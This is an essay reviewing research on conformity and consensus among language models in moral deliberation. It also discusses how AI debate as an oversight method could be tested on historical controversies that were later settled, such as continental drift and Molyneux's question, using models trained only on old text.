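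*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that in some model families, copies of a model end a discussion with opinions outside the range they started with, which averaging alone could not produce. But discussion doesn't always make models more extreme. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) tried to reproduce group polarization, in which people who already lean one way lean further after talking. Telling the models to say what they really thought made them discuss two and a half times as much, but their ratings stayed near the middle.

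Part of the shift that Keshmirian and colleagues measured might come from the instructions, since only the groups were told to seek consensus. Gemini's verdicts on the Reddit posts changed for a similar reason. A control group with the same instructions but no messages from other models would help separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the discussion.

Whether the shift is an improvement depends on the moral theory. The ratings are consistent with what a utilitarian could say, that discussion helped the models overcome squeamishness about pushing someone, and with what a deontologist could say, that it talked them out of a sound objection to killing.

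### Holding out against a majority

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) controlled the other participants' opinions. A model first rated a moral dilemma on a seven-point scale, then read arguments from three copies of itself that had been told which positions to defend. The number of copies on its side ranged from none to three. The experiment used 78 dilemmas and seven models.

The two less capable models, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, lost confidence in their first answer more or less steadily as the number of opponents grew. The five more capable models generally stayed confident until all three copies opposed them. Wang and Koch counted a model as conforming if its final probability for its first answer was below 50%. When all three copies opposed them, the more capable models conformed in 41.5% of trials and the less capable ones in 91.5%. Three of the more capable models became most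 confident in their first answer when they had one ally and two opponents, even more than when everyone agreed with them.

The researchers point out that the number of opponents is not evidence. But each additional opponent also brought another argument, so a model that yielded to three may have been responding to the arguments. Other experiments offer clearer signs of social pressure. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), four of six models conformed more when the set-up included names, and five of six when it included an evaluation, though neither makes the other side more likely to be right. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Llama 3 70B's conformity rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the opposing majority shrank from six to three.

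The stated source of an answer had a large effect on older models. When Wang and Koch told GPT-4o that it had previously given an answer it did not favour, it came to prefer that answer 91% of the time. It did so 44% of the time when they attributed the answer to the user and 17% when they attributed it to another AI. Newer models were much less affected.

Making models less conformist is only a partial solution, because it can also make them reject corrections. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) measures how often a model keeps a right answer when its peers are wrong, and how often it accepts a right answer from them after making a mistake. Six methods of reducing conformity shared the same trade-off between the two. A trainer can choose a point on that trade-off when the answers are known, but can't tell which changes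 of mind are corrections when the question is a moral dilemma.

### When agreement is evidence

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem explains why people trust a majority. Suppose an odd number of judges, N, choose between a right answer and a wrong one, and each is right with probability p, independently of the rest. The probability that the majority is right is

Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (N + 1)/2 to N,

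where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of N. With five judges who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that exactly three are right is 34.6%, that four are right 25.9%, and that all five are right 7.8%. The majority is therefore right about 68% of the time. If p is above one half, this probability approaches 100% as N grows.

If the five judges always agree, the majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single judge. For votes that are partly correlated, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the effective number of judges as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their votes. With five judges and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 1.7.

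*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model in three different ways to classify speakers at council meetings, with accuracies of 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7%. A majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time if the errors had been independent, but it was right 87.7% of the time.

Discussion can make independent votes correlated. Suppose the five judges, each 60% accurate, vote independently and split three to two. Such a majority is right 60% of the time. The two in the minority then read the other answers and give in, making the vote unanimous. A trainer who saw only the final vote might mistake it for unanimous agreement among five independent judges, which would be right 88% of the time. The trainer should at least record what each model said before the discussion. Rising confidence is also a poor guide, because *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) found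 that models' confidence tends to increase during moral debates.

Discussion could also do better than a vote if a model with the right answer gave reasons that convinced the others. The possible gain is sometimes large. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Discussion would bring the group closer to 98.4% if it spread the best reasons, but would leave it near 84.3% if it spread the most common answer. Experimenters can test which happens because the law questions have an answer key.

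The jury theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. If there is no correct answer to whether the parent may choose a child, no judge can be right 60% of the time, and a larger majority means only that more judges share an attitude. Even if there is one, the trainer still needs to know that each judge is right more than half the time, which can't be determined from the votes alone.

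### Rewarding models for agreeing

Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, made the reward depend on agreement. Two copies of Qwen3-14B took opposing roles in a moral dilemma, such as protecting confidentiality and seeking justice, and had up to seven turns to find a solution. GPT-4o-mini judged whether they had agreed and, if so, scored the solution from 0 to 5 for how well it served an ideal called Collective Agency, which combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. The reward was zero if they had not agreed. During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds needed fell from 2.3 to 1.9.

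In one test case, a client tells a therapist about a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. Reporting it would break confidentiality and end the therapist's career. The trained model recommended guiding the client to confess voluntarily, and claimed that this would free the innocent person. GPT-5.2, the judge, preferred this to the original model's plan to disclose the crime anonymously. The advice is sensible as a first step, but it doesn't settle whether the therapist should break confidentiality if the client refuses. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise.

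Like the Habermas Machine, this method suits people who need a plan they can all accept. To improve moral reasoning, a trainer would also want a participant who is rewarded for asking what happens if the client refuses. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest adding dissenting voices to groups, and debate training includes a critic whose role is to dissent. Instructions alone can also increase disagreement somewhat. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told models to prioritise convincing their opponent, the share of discussions between GPT-4.1 and Claude that ended without agreement rose from 9.4% to 18.4%.

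If no model in the group dissents, training on the agreed answers might shift a model's moral judgments further with each round. Suppose a trainer fine-tuned a model on its group ratings of personal dilemmas, so that it also gave more permissive ratings when alone. Copies of the new model could then discuss the same dilemmas and shift again. Keshmirian and colleagues did not train on the ratings, so it is unknown whether the shift would continue or level off. An experimenter could find out by repeating the cycle a few times, and could also include dilemmas in which nearly everyone agrees that the harm is wrong. If the model started to approve of that harm too, the trainer would have good reason to distrust its new answers to the disputed dilemmas.

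## Testing debate on controversies that were later settled

Researchers could test debate on questions that were once open but have since been settled. For example, geologists argued for half a century about whether the continents move, and almost all of them now agree that they do. For each dispute, the researchers would choose a date before it ended, give the debaters and the judge only what people knew by then, and check whether the judge sides with the view that later evidence confirmed. For comparison, the judge would also decide the same disputes without a debate.

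In the experiments with a hidden story, the right answer was in the text. With a controversy that was later settled, the judge would have to weigh incomplete evidence that well-informed people interpret differently, which is closer to judging a debate in philosophy. A limited search found no study that has tested debate this way, or on forecasting questions such as who will win an election, even though these eventually get a definite answer. But researchers have built some of the parts such a test would need.

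### Keeping the answer out of the debate

Every current chatbot has learned that continents move. Asking a model to act as if its training had ended earlier does not reliably remove its later knowledge, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Extra training on old documents is not enough either. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that readers could still distinguish the output of a model trained this way from real historical text.

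The alternative is to train a new model only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller one, TypewriterLM, trained on text from 1700 to 1913. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes a family of models trained on scientific text, each with a different cut-off year, so an experimenter could match the cut-off to the dispute. But the SciTBERT models learn to fill in missing words and couldn't argue a case.

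Some information from after the cut-off still gets into these models. talkie can produce a few facts about the Second World War and the United Nations. TypewriterLM had learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because the archive dated some long-running periodicals by the year they began. Luo and colleagues tested several of these models on 1,744 historical events. talkie could explain and date 34.5% of the events before its cut-off and none of the 1,025 after it. One version of TypewriterLM could do so for 6.2% of the events before its cut-off and one of the 1,168 after it. This is encouraging, but the test may miss leaked information if a model can't recall most of its training text.

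These models would also be weak debaters. On an easy multiple-choice test of school science, talkie was right 56% of the time and TypewriterLM 43%, compared with 77% for Qwen3-4B, a small modern model. If their debates didn't favour the side that turned out to be right, the method might be at fault, or the debaters might be bad at arguing. Levine and colleagues plan larger models and estimate that there is enough old text to train one that matches the original ChatGPT.

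The judge needs the same early cut-off as the debaters. To make talkie better at following instructions, Levine and colleagues trained it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging its responses, and an earlier version answered in lists after this stage. If a modern model judged debates about continental drift during training, it would probably reward whichever debater said that continents move, and the debaters would learn from their rewards how the controversy was settled.

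Forecasting questions would allow stronger debaters, because a current model can debate an event that hasn't happened yet and the experimenter can score the verdict later. To avoid the wait, researchers sometimes write questions about past events and back-date them. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) instructs the model that writes the questions to leave out anything that implies a later date. A question can still give away its answer just by being asked, because someone writing questions from an article about a minister's resignation is more likely to ask whether that minister will resign.

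*Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* avoids prior knowledge in another way, by using 106 questions about three fictional continents. But the answers depend on a description that the debaters can read, much as in the hidden-story experiments.

### Continental drift in 1930

talkie's cut-off suits this case well. The meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since drifted apart. He published the fourth edition of his book in 1929 and died the next year, and most geologists did not accept drift until the 1960s.

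Suppose Alice argues for continental drift and Bob says that the continents have always been where they are now. According to the summary in *Quantum Abduction* (2025), Alice could point to matching fossils on both sides of an ocean, scratches left by glaciers in what are now the tropics, and geological formations that continue from Africa into South America. Bob could reply that animals had crossed on land bridges and that mountains had formed as the Earth cooled and shrank. He could also object that there was no direct evidence that continents were moving and no good account of what could move them, which an article in Scientific American calls Wegener's greatest problem. Wegener thought that longitude measurements showed the movement, but Mental Floss notes that they were not accurate enough.

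Alice may not have deserved to win. Perhaps a careful judge in 1930 would have given continental drift a 30% chance. If the test counts that estimate as an error, it penalises good judgement.

In *Explanatory coherence* (1989), the philosopher Paul Thagard describes ECHO, a program he applied to more than a dozen scientific and legal disputes. Like ArgRank, ECHO rates claims by how well they fit together, but it uses information about which claims explain which others. By this standard, Wegener's hypotheses fit very well with his other beliefs but badly with much of what his opponents took to be known. The score depends on whose background beliefs go into the program, so we can't use it to determine who had the better case.

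The blog Planned Obsolescence argues that science has conservative rules about which evidence counts, and so gets to the truth much more slowly than some farsighted individuals do. If that happened with continental drift, a judge who backed Wegener in 1930 may have had good reason to, and not just been lucky. But it's unclear whether it did, and *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* finds that scholars still interpret the acceptance of drift in quite different ways.

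The experimenter could solve part of the problem by asking judges for probabilities and comparing them with the outcomes of many disputes. Of the views that good judges rate at 30%, about 30% should turn out to be right. But even ideal judges would sometimes favour the losing side, and nobody knows how often. A judge who was right in 70% of disputes might have done as well as the evidence allowed, or much worse.

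The wording of the question matters too. Wegener was right that the continents had moved but wrong about how, since plates of the Earth's crust move and carry the continents. Alice is right if the question is whether the continents have moved, but Bob has a good case if it is whether Wegener's theory is correct. Someone who knows the outcome will tend to ask the first question. They may also give the debaters evidence that includes the fossils but leaves out the bad measurements of longitude.

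Modern language could also put a date-limited model at a disadvantage. Luo and colleagues had a modern model rewrite everyday multiple-choice questions in an older style, with settings from before 1800. On the rewritten questions, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%.

### Molyneux's question

The second case began as a thought experiment. In 1688, William Molyneux asked whether a person born blind, who had learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch, could tell by looking which was which if they gained sight. Molyneux and the philosopher John Locke thought not, because the person would have had no chance to learn how felt shapes look. Leibniz thought the person could work it out, because a cube has corners and a sphere doesn't, whether seen or felt.

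*Investigating what felt shapes look like* explains that, on today's standard reading, the question is whether sight and touch share a spatial structure, and the person isn't allowed to infer the answer. Leibniz could therefore be right about the question as he understood it and still lose a modern debate.

For a long time, neither side had much evidence. *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration* recounts that in the early eighteenth century, the surgeon William Cheselden removed cataracts from people born blind. He reported that one boy could not at first recognise shapes. This supported Molyneux, though an eye may not work well straight after surgery. Leibniz's side could cite a twentieth-century patient known as SB, who could read a clock after his operation but couldn't judge distance. But SB had been able to see a little in his first year of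 life.

*Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* (Cheng, 2015) describes an experiment with five newly sighted people that Richard Held and colleagues published in 2011. Participants felt or saw a shape made of Lego blocks, then picked it out from two. They were right 98% of the time using only touch and 92% using only sight. When they felt the shape and then looked for it by sight, they were right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Five days later, without explicit training, they were right about 80% of the time. Held and colleagues concluded that the answer to Molyneux's question is probably no.

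Several philosophers doubted that the experiment had tested the question. John Schwenkler argued that the participants may have matched what they saw by simple features, such as the number of lines, without really seeing the shapes. If so, they would have failed the crucial task whatever sight and touch have in common. He suggested making the objects move, or using simpler or flat shapes. Kevin Connolly doubted that newly sighted people could use depth cues from movement, but he liked the idea of flat shapes, which participants could feel as raised lines. Cheng replied that most blind children have trouble recognising even circles and squares this way, so they would need a lot of practice before surgery.

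An experimenter who held this debate with a 2010 cut-off would have to decide what counts as the right answer. If she chose "no", Schwenkler could object that nobody has shown it. She could instead ask the judge to predict whether newly sighted people in the experiment will be good at matching felt shapes to seen ones straight after surgery. That question has a clear answer, but it leaves out much of what the philosophers disagreed about. Schwenkler (2015), in *Multimodal Theories of Recognition and Their Relation to Molyneux's Question*, accepts that a belief in innate concepts predicts success only if the senses also share a common code. Someone who believes in innate concepts can therefore accept the result and deny that the senses share a code.

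### How many disputes the test needs

Suppose the judge picks the right side in 30 of 50 disputes, or 60%. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 0.07. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of 60%, or about 46% to 74%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The experimenter would need about 93 disputes for the interval around a score of 60% to exclude 50%.

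Holding each debate 100 times would produce 5,000 verdicts, but it wouldn't solve this. She would learn very precisely how the judge decides these 50 disputes and not much about how it decides any others.

A researcher also needs to know whether the debate helped. Suppose the judge decides the same 50 disputes with and without a debate, and the debate changes 12 verdicts, eight from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. If debate did not affect accuracy, a split at least this uneven would still occur 39% of the time.

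### The shortage of settled questions in philosophy

An experimenter could probably find 93 settled disputes in the history of science, but philosophy has far fewer. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), Chalmers argues that philosophers have converged on the truth about their big questions much less than scientists have about theirs. Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems David Hilbert set out in 1900 and partly solved seven more. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*, and they have come close on almost none. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) also finds a lack of convergence, even though philosophers now publish much more.

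Chalmers attributes this partly to the arguments' premises. An argument for a strong philosophical conclusion almost always has a premise that opponents can deny without much difficulty, as Bob denies Addition. The argument may still persuade someone who has no opinion yet, such as a debate judge with no view on Addition, and Chalmers says that philosophers often call an argument good because it can persuade such people. But he doubts that many of these arguments would persuade every competent person who started out undecided, because the most able philosophers disagree about the big questions roughly as much as the rest do.

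Many philosophers reply that questions leave philosophy once somebody finds a way to answer them, as happened with those of physics and psychology. Chalmers thinks there is some truth in this, but notes that psychology has done little to settle how the mind is related to the body. This means that the settled disputes available for testing debate are mostly ones that evidence or proof could decide, which may not be true of the dispute about Addition.

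Philosophers agree on some smaller points, usually that a particular theory is false. One such theory is that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose you mistake a dog in a field for a sheep, and a real sheep happens to be hidden behind it. You have good reason to believe there is a sheep in the field, and you are right, but you don't know it. Edmund Gettier published counterexamples of this sort in 1963, and nearly all philosophers accept that they refute the theory. Two models whose training data ends in 1960 could debate the theory, and the experimenter could see whether the critic finds such a case and whether the judge accepts it.

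Another candidate comes from a 2018 post on Oxford University Press's blog. Philosophers once asked how historical events could have causes, if causes require strict laws and history has none. Donald Davidson and others answered by showing that the link between causes and laws is looser than the question implied. A debate between two fixed answers might have missed this solution, because it required rejecting part of the question.

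### Borrowing methods from questions with feedback

Settled disputes might still help a trainer choose a method. She could see what works on questions where people eventually get feedback and use it where they don't, as in Shulman's plan for choosing between AI systems. For example, she could find out which kinds of argument misled judges in old scientific disputes and teach new judges to look out for them. She could also compare debate rules, such as word limits or cross-examination, and keep those that produced the most correct verdicts.

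Some lessons from old scientific disputes would probably carry over to philosophy. A judge who has learned to check whether a debater is changing the meaning of a word can do the same when Alice talks about "a life worth living". But philosophy may also need kinds of reasoning that scientific disputes don't test. Those disputes could teach a judge how much to count a missing mechanism against a theory, which was a serious objection to Wegener's. That objection doesn't arise when Alice and Bob compare worlds A and Z, and settling a scientific dispute rarely shows whether a moral intuition was right.

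Comparing many methods also requires more disputes. Suppose the experimenter tried 20 sets of rules on 50 disputes, and none was better than tossing a coin. If the results were independent, there would still be an 88% chance that at least one set would score 60% or more. She would have to retest the highest-scoring set on new disputes, and would need about 93 of them for another score of 60% to rule out chance.
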